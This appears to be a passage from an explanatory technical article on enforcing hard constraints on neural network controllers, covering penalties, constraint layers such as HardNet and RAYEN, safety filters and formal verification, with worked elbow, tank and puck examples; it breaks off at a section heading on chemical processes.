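# Hard constraints on neural network controllers: what formal guarantees can and cannot cover

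## Learned controllers and what a hard constraint promises

A learned controller is a neural network that takes a machine's state as input and outputs the next command. Training sets the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, from examples or by trial and error. This can make the machine behave well on average, but most machines also have limits that no single command may break, such as the range of a joint or the gap to the car in front. A hard constraint is a condition that every output must meet, whatever the input and weights. Researchers look for ways to guarantee such conditions by mathematical proof instead of relying on long experience with the machine. Similar constraints apply to programs that write computer code, where the output must follow rules of grammar instead of joint limits.

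### The control loop

The state is the measured condition of the machine, and the action is the command sent to it at one time step. Sensors measure the state, the network computes an action, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure again.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for checking such loops. One of its test cases is a car's cruise controller, a small network with five layers of 20 neurons (simple computing units) each. Every 0.1 seconds the network receives five numbers: the set speed, the desired time gap to the car ahead, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. It outputs an acceleration, which stays in force until the next reading. Other test cases need a new action every 0.02 seconds (a cart that balances a pole) or only once a second (a docking spacecraft).

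In a control loop, each action changes the state the network reads next, so a small error can lead to a state that training never covered, where the next error may be larger.

### One joint and its feasible set

For example, a robot arm might have an elbow that can bend from 0 to 150 degrees. The action u is the target angle to which a motor drives the elbow, and the hard constraint is 0 ≤ u ≤ 150. The feasible set is the set of all outputs that meet the constraints for a given input, here every angle from 0 to 150. This set can change with the state. A limit of 120 degrees while the gripper holds a heavy load would shrink it to every angle from 0 to 120.

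Both sets are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Now suppose the arm may swing through the range between 60 and 80 degrees but must not stop there, because the forearm would block a camera. The feasible set splits into two pieces, 0 to 60 and 80 to 150, and is no longer convex, because 50 and 90 are both allowed but 70, halfway between them, is not.

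A bad output is easier to repair when the set of allowed values is convex. In the convex case, raw outputs of 153 and 153.1 degrees both have a single nearest allowed value, 150. With the gap between 60 and 80, a raw output of 69.9 moves to 60 and a raw output of 70.1 moves to 80, so a change of 0.2 degrees in the network's output changes the arm's angle by 20 degrees.

### Why a penalty gives no promise

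The usual way to teach a network a limit is a soft constraint, which adds a penalty to the training loss whenever an output breaks the limit. This is easy to program and can be applied to almost any condition. *CAffNet* (2026) acknowledges that penalties can work well in practice but says they give no hard guarantee.

The elbow alone shows part of the problem. Suppose that for some input the task would go best at 160 degrees, so the loss is (u − 160)², and training adds a penalty of λ(u − 150)² for any angle above 150. The angle that minimizes the total is then 150 + 10/(1 + λ). This is 151 degrees with λ = 9 and 150.1 with λ = 99, and no finite λ brings it down to 150. *CSPO* (2026) states the general rule that with smooth penalties like this one, the penalized problem typically matches the constrained one only as the weight goes to infinity. Some penalties with a kink match it at a finite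 weight. If the penalty is λ(u − 150), without the square, the minimizing angle is exactly 150 once λ reaches 20. But an exact match requires further conditions, and *CSPO* warns that large weights can make training noisy and the resulting behavior too cautious.

That calculation also makes the method look better than it is in practice, because it picks the best angle for each input separately. Real training adjusts one set of weights to reduce the loss over a finite sample of inputs, and it detects violations only at those inputs. In an experiment in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), a network had to fit noisy data with a curve that never falls, and the penalty was computed from the slope at a fixed grid of points. The penalty went to zero while the curve still fell between the grid points, so someone watching only the training log would have concluded that the network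 had learned the rule.

Penalties offer even less assurance on unfamiliar inputs, where no training example has tied the output to the limit. Min and Azizan (2024) state in *HardNet* that penalties offer no assurance on inputs far from the training data, and that outputs often break constraints slightly even on familiar inputs. An accurate network can still exceed the limit. If the ideal command is 149.9 degrees and the network is accurate to within half a degree, it can output 150.4. For controllers trained by trial and error, *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) states that even the best possible controller for the penalized cost may break the constraint, even without any learning error. The section on joint limits reports how often this happened in measured trials.

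### Three routes to a guarantee

One way to enforce the constraint is to build it into the network. A constraint layer is a final stage that maps any raw output into the feasible set and is active during training. For the elbow, it can be a single formula, u = 150/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the raw output. When z is 0, the command is 75 degrees; when z is 10, it is 149.99; and no value of z gives more than 150. This limit holds whether the network is trained or has random weights. *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) uses this kind of layer to limit commands, and describes that as less challenging than limiting the state the machine ends up in.

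A network can also obey a constraint without being useful, as when it always outputs 75 degrees and so never breaks the elbow's limit. Min and Azizan therefore ask whether a constraint layer reduces a network's ability to represent good behavior. They prove that networks with their layer can still approximate any constraint-obeying function in a broad class as closely as desired.

The next route leaves the network unchanged and adds a safety filter, a separate component that corrects an action just before the machine executes it. The filter can be added to a controller that somebody else has already trained, but that network has learned nothing about the filter. If the elbow network keeps outputting 160 degrees and the filter keeps cutting this to 150, the arm stays at its limit, even though nobody chose that position as a good way to do the task. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning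 Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, report that filters with fixed, hand-tuned settings often suit the controller badly and restrict it more than safety requires. They instead train the controller and the settings together, which is a return to the built-in route.

The remaining route is verification: take a finished network, change nothing, and try to prove that it already obeys the condition.

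### What verification can settle

A verification task has a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. For the elbow, the precondition might be "any state with a full gripper" and the postcondition "the output is at most 120". A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an allowed input that produces a forbidden output) or no answer. Testing a million states could find a counterexample but could not prove that none exists, because the precondition covers infinitely many states.

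The difficulty comes from the neurons. A common type, the ReLU, passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so each one splits the problem into two cases. A hundred of them allow up to 2^100 combinations, about 10^30. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the limiting factor for solver-based methods. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that delays the case splits as long as possible, and tested it on the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Today's strongest tools first compute a range that is certain to contain the output. If the range for the elbow is 2 to 118, the proof is done. A range of −5 to 131 is inconclusive, because the computed range can be wider than the true one. The tool then splits the problem into parts and computes a range for each, repeating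 this until it has an answer or runs out of time.

A yearly competition tests how far neural network verification can go. In the 2026 round, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. It settled all 186 tasks for ACAS Xu, whose networks have about 13,000 weights each. On a set of image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, it settled 160 of 200, compared with 129 of 200 in the previous year's round. In the hardest set, which used six classifiers trained specifically to be provable, 22 of 60 tasks remained open. The set's designer had first run 60,000 checks on these six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 ended without an answer.

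How hard a network is to verify depends as much on its type and the range of inputs to cover as on its number of weights. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tool settled all 18 tasks on a network with 138 million weights, but only 125 of 200 on two small vision transformers with about 70,000 weights each. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the designers of the transformer tasks had removed the easy cases beforehand. Some of the 18 tasks on the large network changed only a single pixel of the image.

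All of these tasks concern a network by itself. For a controller, the condition to prove is usually about the machine's behavior over time, so the tool has to track a whole set of possible states through repeated passes of the control loop, and its overestimate of that set grows with each pass. The networks in the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, but there are still some cases that no tool can verify. In one, a docking spacecraft must keep its speed under a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulated runs appear to obey the limit, but none of the four tools could prove that the spacecraft does so from all the required starting states. One tool succeeded after the range of starting velocities was halved.

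### A guarantee is a theorem with premises

Each of the three routes guarantees that the output meets a stated condition if certain premises hold. The theorem of Min and Azizan has two premises. For every input, at least one output must satisfy the constraints, and the constraints must be independent of one another in a precise algebraic sense, so there can be no more two-sided limits than output variables. For curved constraints, *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, its layer's output comes within any chosen tolerance of the feasible set. This is a weaker guarantee than one that the output lies inside the set.

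A pendulum example in the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues shows that a guarantee can depend on a seemingly technical assumption. Three tools modeled the controller as it was designed, with each command held for 0.05 seconds, and proved that the pendulum reaches its target range in time and stays there. The fourth tool, which can only handle a controller that updates continuously, found a run that misses the target with the same network and pendulum. Both results are correct for the models of the loop that the tools used.

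Almost nothing can go wrong with the elbow formula above if the condition concerns only the command. If the condition concerns the arm itself or the people near it, the guarantee depends on more premises, five of which the later sections test.

- The condition is written down. A theorem covers the stated condition and nothing else. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot told to wash a cup: it can carry out every motion successfully and leave the cup dirty, because cleanliness needs a measurable criterion of its own.
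- An allowed output always exists. If one rule keeps a loaded elbow below 120 degrees and another demands at least 130 to stay clear of a person, the feasible set is empty and no layer or filter can return a point of it.
- The model is right. A command of 149 degrees keeps the elbow within its range only if the motor does not overshoot by two. The stability result in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) holds for a learned stand-in that is close to the true system, and *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) warns that soft limits on a model's predictions do not guarantee that the disturbed plant will respect them. Even arithmetic belongs here. Many proofs assume exact numbers while computers round, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a condition on one machine and not on another.
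- The measurements are right. If the load sensor reads "empty" while the gripper is full, a correct filter will correctly allow 150 degrees. Gao and colleagues note that a robot's sensors run at different rates, with different noise and delay, and that a camera image can leave an object's mass and friction uncertain.
- The computation finishes in time. A filter that needs 30 milliseconds is no use in a loop that runs every 20. Some correction methods approach the feasible set step by step, and Min and Azizan point out that these may not have reached it after any fixed number of steps. The world also moves while the computer works, so a target that was safe at the moment of measurement can be out of date when the motor receives it.

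## Correcting an output so that it obeys linear and convex limits

The elbow in the previous section had one output and one fixed range, so a short formula could keep its command within the limit. Most controllers send several commands at once, and a limit can apply to them jointly. Two motors on one power supply, for example, may each stay within their own range but together draw too much power. A constraint layer for such limits has to compute which commands to change and by how much.

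### Fixed ranges

The simplest constraint layers are squashing functions, which compress any number into a bounded range, as the elbow's formula does. For a range from l to u, the formula becomes l + (u − l)/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the raw output. Both ends of the range can depend on the input. If a heavy load lowers the elbow's limit from 150 to 120 degrees, z = 0 gives 60 degrees instead of 75.

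*RAYEN* (Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues, 2023) notes that a few other constraints have equally short formulas. A ReLU keeps an output from going negative. A softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so a controller could use it to divide a fixed amount of power among three motors. Raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Now suppose that no motor may take more than half the power. Cutting the first share to 0.5 leaves 0.17 to reassign, and the softmax formula doesn't specify how to divide it among the other motors. Combined limits like these need a more general method.

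### One linear limit

A linear limit on a list of outputs y has the form a·y ≤ b, where a·y means multiplying the matching entries of a and y and adding the results. For example, "the first output must be at least as large as the second" is the limit −y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0, so a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. With two outputs, the feasible set is everything on one side of a straight line.

If the raw output y breaks the limit, the shortest way back runs at right angles to that line, which is the direction of a. The corrected output is therefore y − ta for some number t. It has to land on the line, so a·(y − ta) = b, which gives t = (a·y − b)/|a|², where |a|² is the sum of the squared entries of a. A raw output that already obeys the limit should stay where it is, so the layer sets the overshoot a·y − b to zero whenever it is negative. A ReLU does exactly this, and the whole correction becomes:

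y − a · ReLU(a·y − b) / |a|²

No other feasible point is closer to y. For any point w that obeys the limit, a·(y − w) is at least the overshoot and at most |a| times the distance between y and w. That distance is therefore at least the overshoot divided by |a|, which is how far the formula moves the output.

Min and Azizan work through the raw output (3, 5). In their version, the limit depends on the input x and requires the first output to be at least x times the second. For x = 1, a is (−1, 1), the overshoot is −3 + 5 = 2 and |a|² is 2, so t = 1 and the corrected output is (4, 4). For x = 2, a is (−1, 2), the overshoot is −3 + 10 = 7 and |a|² is 5, so t = 1.4 and the corrected output is (4.4, 2.2).

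Control researchers used this formula before *HardNet*, for instance to learn controllers that provably stabilize a machine. It handles only one inequality at a time.

### Several limits that change with the input

Suppose the first output also must not exceed 3.5. Correcting for the two limits in turn moves (3, 5) to (4, 4), then (3.5, 4), (3.75, 3.75), (3.5, 3.75), and so on. The outputs approach (3.5, 3.5), the feasible point nearest to (3, 5), but never reach it. After ten rounds, the second output is still about 0.001 too high.

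HardNet-Aff, the main method in *HardNet*, corrects all the limits in one step. It stacks the vectors a as the rows of a matrix A and gives each row a lower bound l and an upper bound u. The matrix and the bounds may all change with the input. The corrected output is:

y + A⁺[ReLU(l − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − u)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

The bracket lists how much each row's value has to rise or fall. Multiplying this list by A⁺, a pseudoinverse of A, gives a change in the outputs that produces exactly those rises and falls, because A times A⁺ is the identity matrix. Any row value outside its bounds therefore moves to the bound it violated, and every other row keeps its value. An equation is a row whose two bounds are equal.

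In the example, (3, 5) breaks only the limit on the difference. The other limit applies only to the first output, so HardNet-Aff holds that output at 3 and lowers the second until the two are equal. The result, (3, 3), is 2 units from the raw output, while the nearest allowed point is only 1.6 units away. The correction would still be (3, 3) if the limit on the first output were 100 instead of 3.5, even though the raw output would then be far from that limit. Without that limit, the correction would be (4, 4).

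The formula assumes, as in the previous section, that an allowed output exists for every input and that the limits are independent. Independence means that A has full row rank, so no row is a weighted sum of the others and there are at most as many rows as outputs. The inverse in A⁺ exists only if A has full row rank. Full row rank also guarantees that an allowed output exists, as long as no lower bound exceeds its upper bound.

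Rows that are almost dependent satisfy the assumption but can produce corrections much larger than necessary. For example, with the limits y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + 0.01y₂ ≤ 1, the raw output (1, 10) overshoots the second limit by 0.1. Lowering y₁ by 0.1 would fix this, but HardNet-Aff holds y₁ at 1 and lowers y₂ from 10 to 0. The result obeys both limits but may be useless as a command.

### What the theorem leaves to training

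A network can still represent good behavior even when the layer moves its outputs this far. Min and Azizan's universal approximation theorem, mentioned in the previous section, applies when a family of networks can approximate every function in some class, as wide enough ReLU networks can. The same networks followed by HardNet-Aff can then approximate every function in the class that obeys the limits. The theorem also requires that the inputs come from a closed and bounded set and that A vary continuously with the input.

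The proof compares the network with a target function that obeys the limits. The target has no overshoot, so the raw output can overshoot only to the extent that it differs from the target, and a small raw error requires only a small correction. The corrected error is at most K = 1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖ times the raw error, where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A raw error below 0.1/K therefore guarantees a corrected error below 0.1. K is about 6 for the limits that turned (3, 5) into (3, 3), and about 400 for the two nearly dependent limits.

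Min and Azizan prove a similar theorem for any convex feasible set if the layer moves each raw output to the nearest allowed point. This move causes no stretching, because on a convex set it never takes an output farther from an allowed target. But there is usually no formula for the nearest point, so the layer has to run an optimization solver for every input.

Both theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or how many examples it would need.

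Correcting the output can stop the network from learning. Suppose the elbow's limit is 150 degrees, the ideal command is 140 and the raw output is 160. The layer outputs 150. Training adjusts the weights according to how the loss responds to small changes in the raw output, but raw outputs of 159 and 161 also become 150, so the loss does not change and its gradient is zero. The network stays at 160, although the ideal command is within the limit. With several outputs, the gradient with respect to the raw output is zero whenever the gradient of the loss at the corrected output is a linear combination of the broken rows.

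Min and Azizan reproduced the problem with a small network that had two outputs and a limit of 0.9 on the second. The network got stuck on the boundary when they trained it on a single example with a small learning rate, although its target was well inside the feasible set. It reached the target when they added a second example or made the learning rate ten times larger. They consider the problem rare in practice because training averages over many examples, some of which still give a useful gradient. To guard against it, they suggest training with an ordinary penalty first and then switching the layer on.

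### Two tests of HardNet

For the first test, Min and Azizan trained networks to reproduce a curve on the range from −2 to 2. Their outputs had to stay above a given bound in some parts of the range and below one in others. All 50 training points lay between −1.2 and 1.2. Over the whole range, the mean squared error was 0.16 for HardNet-Aff, 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for a network trained with a penalty. DC3, an older method that reduces violations through repeated small corrections, reached 1.15. HardNet-Aff never broke a bound, while the worst violations of the other three averaged between 2.3 and 3.7.

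Much of the gain in accuracy comes from the bounds themselves, which lie close to the true curve in the regions without training data. At x = 2 the curve is at −2 and its upper bound is at −1.5, and at x = −2 the curve touches its lower bound. A network that obeys the bounds can hardly be far off there. When the training points covered the whole range, HardNet-Aff was no more accurate than the plain network, with an error of 0.06 against 0.04, but the plain network still broke the bounds by up to 0.73.

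In the other test, the network had to replace an optimization solver. Each problem had 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. Those 100 constraints are the most that full row rank permits for 100 outputs. The network trained directly on the objective to be minimized, without any solved examples.

| Method | Average cost (lower is better) | Broken equations, out of 50 | Time for the test set |
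|---|---|---|---|
| Solver (IPOPT) | −14.28 | 0 | 1,182 ms |
| HardNet-Aff | −14.10 | 0 | 6.7 ms |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 9.6 ms |
| Network with penalty | −13.13 | 50 | 0.4 ms |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 50 | 0.3 ms |

HardNet-Aff was about 177 times as fast as the solver, and its objective value was 1.3% worse. The plain network's low objective value is meaningless because its outputs did not satisfy the equations. Training HardNet-Aff took 22 minutes, so it saves time overall only if the same kind of problem must be solved many times with new numbers, as is normal for a controller. Min and Azizan also steered a simulated vehicle around obstacles, a test that belongs with the section on keeping a whole path safe.

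### More limits than outputs

Requiring full row rank rules out some ordinary cases. One example is adding a shared power budget, y₁ + y₂ ≤ 5, to the two limits on (3, 5). There are then three rows for two outputs, so the inverse in the formula no longer exists. With a pseudoinverse instead, the formula gives (2.67, 2.5), which adds up to 5.17 and exceeds the budget.

*CAffNet* removes the restriction by trying combinations of limits. If the raw output breaks any limit, the layer considers every group of one or more limits, up to the number of outputs. For each group, it finds the point nearest the raw output where all the limits in the group hold with equality. It discards the points that break some other limit and keeps the one closest to the raw output. The example has six groups, and only two of the resulting points obey every limit, (2.5, 2.5) and (3.5, 1.5). The layer keeps the first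 because it is closer to (3, 5). As long as the feasible set is not empty, at least one point obeys every limit, because the boundary of a set with straight sides contains a corner, edge or face that one of the groups describes exactly.

A second network can shift each of these results along the boundary, so that training can find a point that suits the task better than the nearest one. But the shifts may make two quite different points equally close to the raw output, and then a tiny change in the input can make the command jump from one to the other.

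The main obstacle is the number of groups, which can reach 2^m − 1 for m limits. *CAffNet* reports a test with only five variables, three equations and five inequalities. Each equation counts as two inequalities, so there are 11 limits and 1,023 groups. The layer met every limit and came closer to the solver's objective than HardNet-Aff, which violated nearly all the equations because the problem does not satisfy its rank assumption. But 1,000 test cases took 1,298 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 for HardNet-Aff and about 25,700 for the solver. A reduced version that tries fewer groups took 714 milliseconds. The full method would be impractical for the 100-variable problem in *HardNet*, because even if a designer first used the equations to eliminate 50 variables, the remaining 50 inequalities would allow about 10^15 groups.

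Larger problems need an iterative method. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) gives each limited combination of outputs its own variable, such as s = y₁ + y₂ for the power budget. The feasible set is then the overlap of two simpler sets, one containing the points that satisfy all the equations, including those that define the new variables, and the other containing the points where every variable is within its own range. Finding the nearest point in either set takes little compute, and the layer alternates between the two in a way that converges on the point in the overlap nearest to the network's original output.

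The final output comes from the first set, so the equations hold exactly however early the layer stops. The inequalities hold only in the limit of infinitely many steps, so strictly they are not hard constraints, although a designer can allow for the remaining error by tightening them slightly. Grontas and colleagues count a solution as good if no violation exceeds 0.001 and its objective value is within 5% of the solver's. Πnet met this standard on the vast majority of test problems, including ones with 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. On the large problems, DC3's errors were too large for practical use, and a layer built from a general-purpose solver needed about 14 hours of training.

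Grontas and colleagues also planned movements for fleets of vehicles, in problems with up to about 9,000 variables. They left out collision avoidance because their method requires a convex feasible set, and the space around an obstacle is not convex. The solutions of nonlinear equations also usually form a nonconvex set, and the next section covers such equations.

### Moving along a ray

Other layers start from a point inside the feasible set and take a step output by the network, instead of finding the nearest feasible point. If the step would leave the set, the layer shortens it. This works for any convex set because a straight line from an interior point crosses the boundary at most once.

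For the three limits in the last example, (2, 1) is an interior point. Suppose the network outputs the step (1, 4), which would lead to (3, 5). The step would reach the first limit after a third of its length, the second after one and a half times its length and the power budget after two fifths. The layer stops at the smallest of these, a third, which gives (2.33, 2.33). Konstantinov and Utkin (2023), in *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks*, derive the general rule. For each limit that the step approaches, the layer divides the remaining room b − a·p by a·r, where p is the interior point and r the step, and it takes the smallest result. The computation grows only with the number of outputs times the number of limits. In their version, the network also outputs what fraction of the distance to the boundary to travel.

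RAYEN also applies the idea to curved limits. A limit can be quadratic, such as a cap on the total strength of a force, or a cone, such as keeping the sideways force on a foot to no more than a fixed share of the downward force so that the foot doesn't slip. A limit can also require that a matrix built from the outputs have no negative eigenvalues. Tordesillas and colleagues report that enforcing 1,000 quadratic limits on 1,000 outputs adds 8 milliseconds to a network's computation. They also used RAYEN to enforce motor limits in a learned walking controller and confirmed on a real four-legged robot that the controller obeyed them.

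RAYEN computes its interior point once, in advance, so the feasible set has to stay the same for every input. If the set changes, the old point may fall outside it, and finding a new one for every input can take as much computation as the projection that the method was meant to avoid.

Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025) solve this problem for linear limits in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*. Before training, they compute a simple rule, linear in the input, whose output obeys the limits for every input in a known range, with as much room to spare as possible. They then blend the network's output with the rule's, giving the rule just enough weight to meet the limits. Suppose the elbow can bend from 0 to 150 degrees, and each kilogram of load, up to five, lowers the upper limit by 10 degrees. The rule might then be 75 degrees minus 5 per kilogram,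 which is always halfway between 0 and the upper limit. With a load of 3 kilograms, the upper limit is 120 and the rule gives 60. If the network outputs 140, the rule gets a weight of 0.25, and the blend is 0.75 × 140 + 0.25 × 60 = 120.

The guarantee covers only inputs in the range used to compute the rule, and a linear rule that always obeys the limits may not exist even when every input has an allowed output. Constante Flores and colleagues tested the method on choosing the output of power plants in five electricity grids and on one investment problem. The method broke no limits, and its average cost was within 1.3% of the optimum for the grids and within 2.4% for the investments, while the rule alone was 9% to 49% off. Each answer took less than 3 milliseconds. The solver gave the exact optimum and was faster on four of the six problems. Their claim that the method is much faster than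 the solver holds in their measurements only for the two largest grids, where the solver needed 4.4 and 5.5 milliseconds.

Shortening a step also brings back the problem of vanishing gradients, because all steps in the same direction that overshoot the boundary end at the same point. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) addresses this with a layer that first shortens the step as RAYEN does and then multiplies it by a factor that rises toward 1 as the raw output moves away from the interior point. For the elbow, with 75 degrees as the interior point and one possible choice of factor, raw outputs of 160 and 170 degrees become 131 and 133 degrees instead of 150 for both. The loss now changes with the raw output, though less and less the farther the output lies from the interior point.

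The layer never quite reaches the boundary, however, and the best command often lies there. It also changes outputs that already obey the limits. With the same factor, a raw output of 140 becomes about 120. Schneider and Kuhn therefore intend the layer to be used from the start of training, not to repair the output of a finished network.

They compared five layers on two tasks. One was to divide money among 11 assets with at most 25% in each, the same kind of constraint as the capped power shares. The score was the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability. The other task was to distribute ride-sharing cars over 150 city zones, where the score was the share of demand served.

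| Layer | Investment score | Time per run | Demand served | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-radial | 0.70 | 0.8 ms | 0.84 | 0.9 ms |
| RAYEN | 0.60 | 0.7 ms | 0.84 | 0.8 ms |
| HardNet (adapted) | 0.46 | 6.9 ms | 0.84 | 13.6 ms |
| Nearest point | 0.44 | 5.8 ms | 0.72 | 10.7 ms |
| DC3 (adapted) | 0.25 | 8.4 ms | 0.84 | 17.2 ms |

The two ray methods are clearly faster, although the comparison puts HardNet at a disadvantage because the investment problem has 12 rows for 11 outputs, which made an extra repair step necessary. The differences in quality are harder to interpret. The soft-radial layer did best on the investment problem, but results there varied considerably between training runs, and four of the five layers tied on the ride-sharing task.

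Moving the output to the nearest allowed point did poorly on both tasks, which Schneider and Kuhn attribute to lost gradients. Grontas and colleagues, whose layer is also designed to find the nearest point, suspect that this choice is one reason it did so well. The two groups tested different problems, and neither result shows which correction is best for training a robot's controller.

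## Obeying the equations of a physical process

A network's predictions of a physical process should satisfy the equations that govern it. For example, a full tank loses as much water as it receives, and a chemical reaction neither creates nor destroys atoms. Engineers train networks to predict such processes because detailed simulations are too slow to run thousands of times, but an ordinary network satisfies these equations only approximately. Chen, Constante Flores and Li (2024) warn in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* that small imbalances can grow when several networks, each modeling one unit of a plant, use one another's predictions as inputs.

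### Balancing a tank

Suppose 10 liters of water per minute flow into a tank with three outlets, and the water level stays constant. A network predicts outflows of 5, 3 and 1.4 liters per minute. These add up to 9.4, so 0.6 liters per minute are missing.

One remedy is completion, in which the network predicts only the first two flows and a final layer computes the third as the remainder, 10 − 5 − 3 = 2. The other is projection, which moves the prediction to the nearest point that satisfies the equation. By the formula for one linear limit in the previous section, projection adds an equal share of the missing water to each flow, so the prediction becomes 5.2, 3.2 and 1.6. Both remedies balance the tank whatever the network's weights are.

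Completion pushes the errors of the other outputs into the computed one. If the two predicted flows have independent errors of about 0.1 each, the third has an error of about 0.14. In a tank with ten outlets, the error in the last flow would be about 0.3. The computed flow can also be negative, for example when the network predicts 6 and 5. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, used completion in a network that predicts how clouds and rising air redistribute heat and water. They computed four outputs from four conservation laws, and these outputs had systematically larger errors than the rest. Giving them more weight in the training loss reduced the problem.

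Chen and colleagues chose projection. Their network, KKT-hPINN, moves each output to the nearest point that satisfies the equations, using the formula that HardNet-Aff's correction reduces to for linear equations without inequalities. They tested it on a simulated reactor that turns benzene and ethylene into ethylbenzene, where each unit of product had to use up one unit of each ingredient. On data scaled so that the largest value was 1, a plain network broke these balances by about 0.1 and a network trained with a penalty by about 0.0001. KKT-hPINN satisfied them exactly, up to the computer's rounding error of about 0.0000001.

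### Where completion breaks down

A nonlinear equation may have several solutions for the missing output, or none. For example, if a puck sliding without friction at 5 meters per second bounces off a rail without losing energy, the two components of its new velocity must satisfy v₁² + v₂² = 25. If a network predicts v₁ = 3, then v₂ could be 4 or −4, and the equation doesn't determine whether the puck moves away from the rail or into it. If the network predicts v₁ = 5.1, no real value of v₂ satisfies the equation. When v₁ is just below 5, a small error in v₁ causes a much larger error in v₂. Raising v₁ from 4.9 to 4.99 lowers the positive solution for v₂ from about 1 to 0.32.

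The Jacobian is the table of slopes that shows how much each equation changes with each output. The general condition for completion is that the part of the Jacobian for the computed outputs must be invertible. For the puck, that part is the single number 2v₂, which is not invertible when v₂ is zero.

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) introduced the first widely used method for nonlinear constraints that is based on completion. The network outputs only as many values as the equations leave free, and a solver computes the rest. If necessary, the solver uses Newton's method, which repeatedly solves linear approximations of the equations. If the result violates an inequality, DC3 adjusts the network's outputs in small steps to reduce the violation, and adjusts the computed values with them so that the equations still hold. Training takes both the completion and the correction into account.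 The correction steps provably converge only for linear constraints. Donti and colleagues expect them to work for nonlinear constraints because training also penalizes violations, so the network's outputs nearly satisfy the constraints before correction.

DC3 was tested on setting the generators of a 57-node power grid, where the equations describe how current flows. Over 100 test cases, its cost was 3.82, compared with 3.81 for a standard solver, and its average violations rounded to 0.00. A plain network reached a lower cost, but its largest violation of an equation was typically 0.19. In three cases DC3's cost was below the true optimum, once by 5.5%, which is possible only if it broke a constraint slightly. DC3 took 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, and the solver took 0.95 seconds on ordinary processors. On an ordinary processor, DC3 took 0.91 seconds, so most of the speedup came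 from the hardware.

### Repeated projection

A formula gives the nearest point on a flat surface, but usually not on a curved one. *ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) therefore replaces the equations with their linear approximation at the network's output, projects the output onto that, and repeats from the new point. If the network predicts a velocity of (3, 3) for the puck, v₁² + v₂² is 18 instead of 25. The slopes there are (6, 6), so the projection moves the prediction by 7 × (6, 6)/72 to about (3.58, 3.58), where the sum of squares is 25.68. The next step brings the sum to 25.005, and the one after that to within a millionth of 25.

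ENFORCE stops when the violation falls below a chosen tolerance or after a maximum number of steps. Linear equations hold exactly after one step. For nonlinear equations, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann prove convergence if the equations are smooth and independent of one another at a feasible point, and the network's output is already close enough to that point. They give no guarantee for an output that starts far away. At an output of (0, 0), the puck's equation has zero slope, so the step is undefined. An output of (1, 0) jumps to (13, 0) in the first step. If the true velocity is (5, 0), this doubles the error, although later steps correct it. During training, ENFORCE discards the projection whenever its first step makes the predictions worse.

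The HardNet-Aff correction can also fail on inequalities, because it changes only quantities that exceed their limits. Suppose the puck's speed may be at most 5 and v₁ at most 8, and the network outputs (6, 2). The correction holds v₁ at 6, where no choice of v₂ brings the speed down to 5. HardNet++ avoids this by adding a positive number ε, the damping, to the diagonal of AAᵀ, the matrix that the HardNet-Aff formula inverts, where A is now the Jacobian. Damping shortens each step and lets quantities already within their limits change somewhat. It also makes the matrix invertible when there are more constraints than outputs.

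The convergence theorem of Goertzen and colleagues concerns V, half the sum of the squared violations. It has four conditions:

- Some output satisfies all the constraints.
- The constraints have bounded slopes.
- V has a slope wherever a violation remains, and this slope is steep enough for the size of the violation. The puck's (0, 0) fails this condition.
- The damping exceeds L/2, where L is an upper bound on how sharply V curves.

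Every step then reduces V by at least a fixed fraction, so the violation falls below any tolerance after enough steps but need not reach zero. This guarantee makes convergence slower. For the puck, L is 100 and the damping has to exceed 50. With a damping of 60, the first three steps from (3, 3) give sums of squares of 22.0, 23.8 and 24.6, and it takes ten steps to get within 0.001 of 25, compared with three for ENFORCE.

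*PL-KKT-hPINN* (Pulsipher, 2026) instead replaces the curved equation with several straight pieces, so that the linear formula applies to each. In tests on a simulated stirred reactor, its violations were much smaller than those of a plain network, and its accuracy was similar.

### Tests on chemical processes

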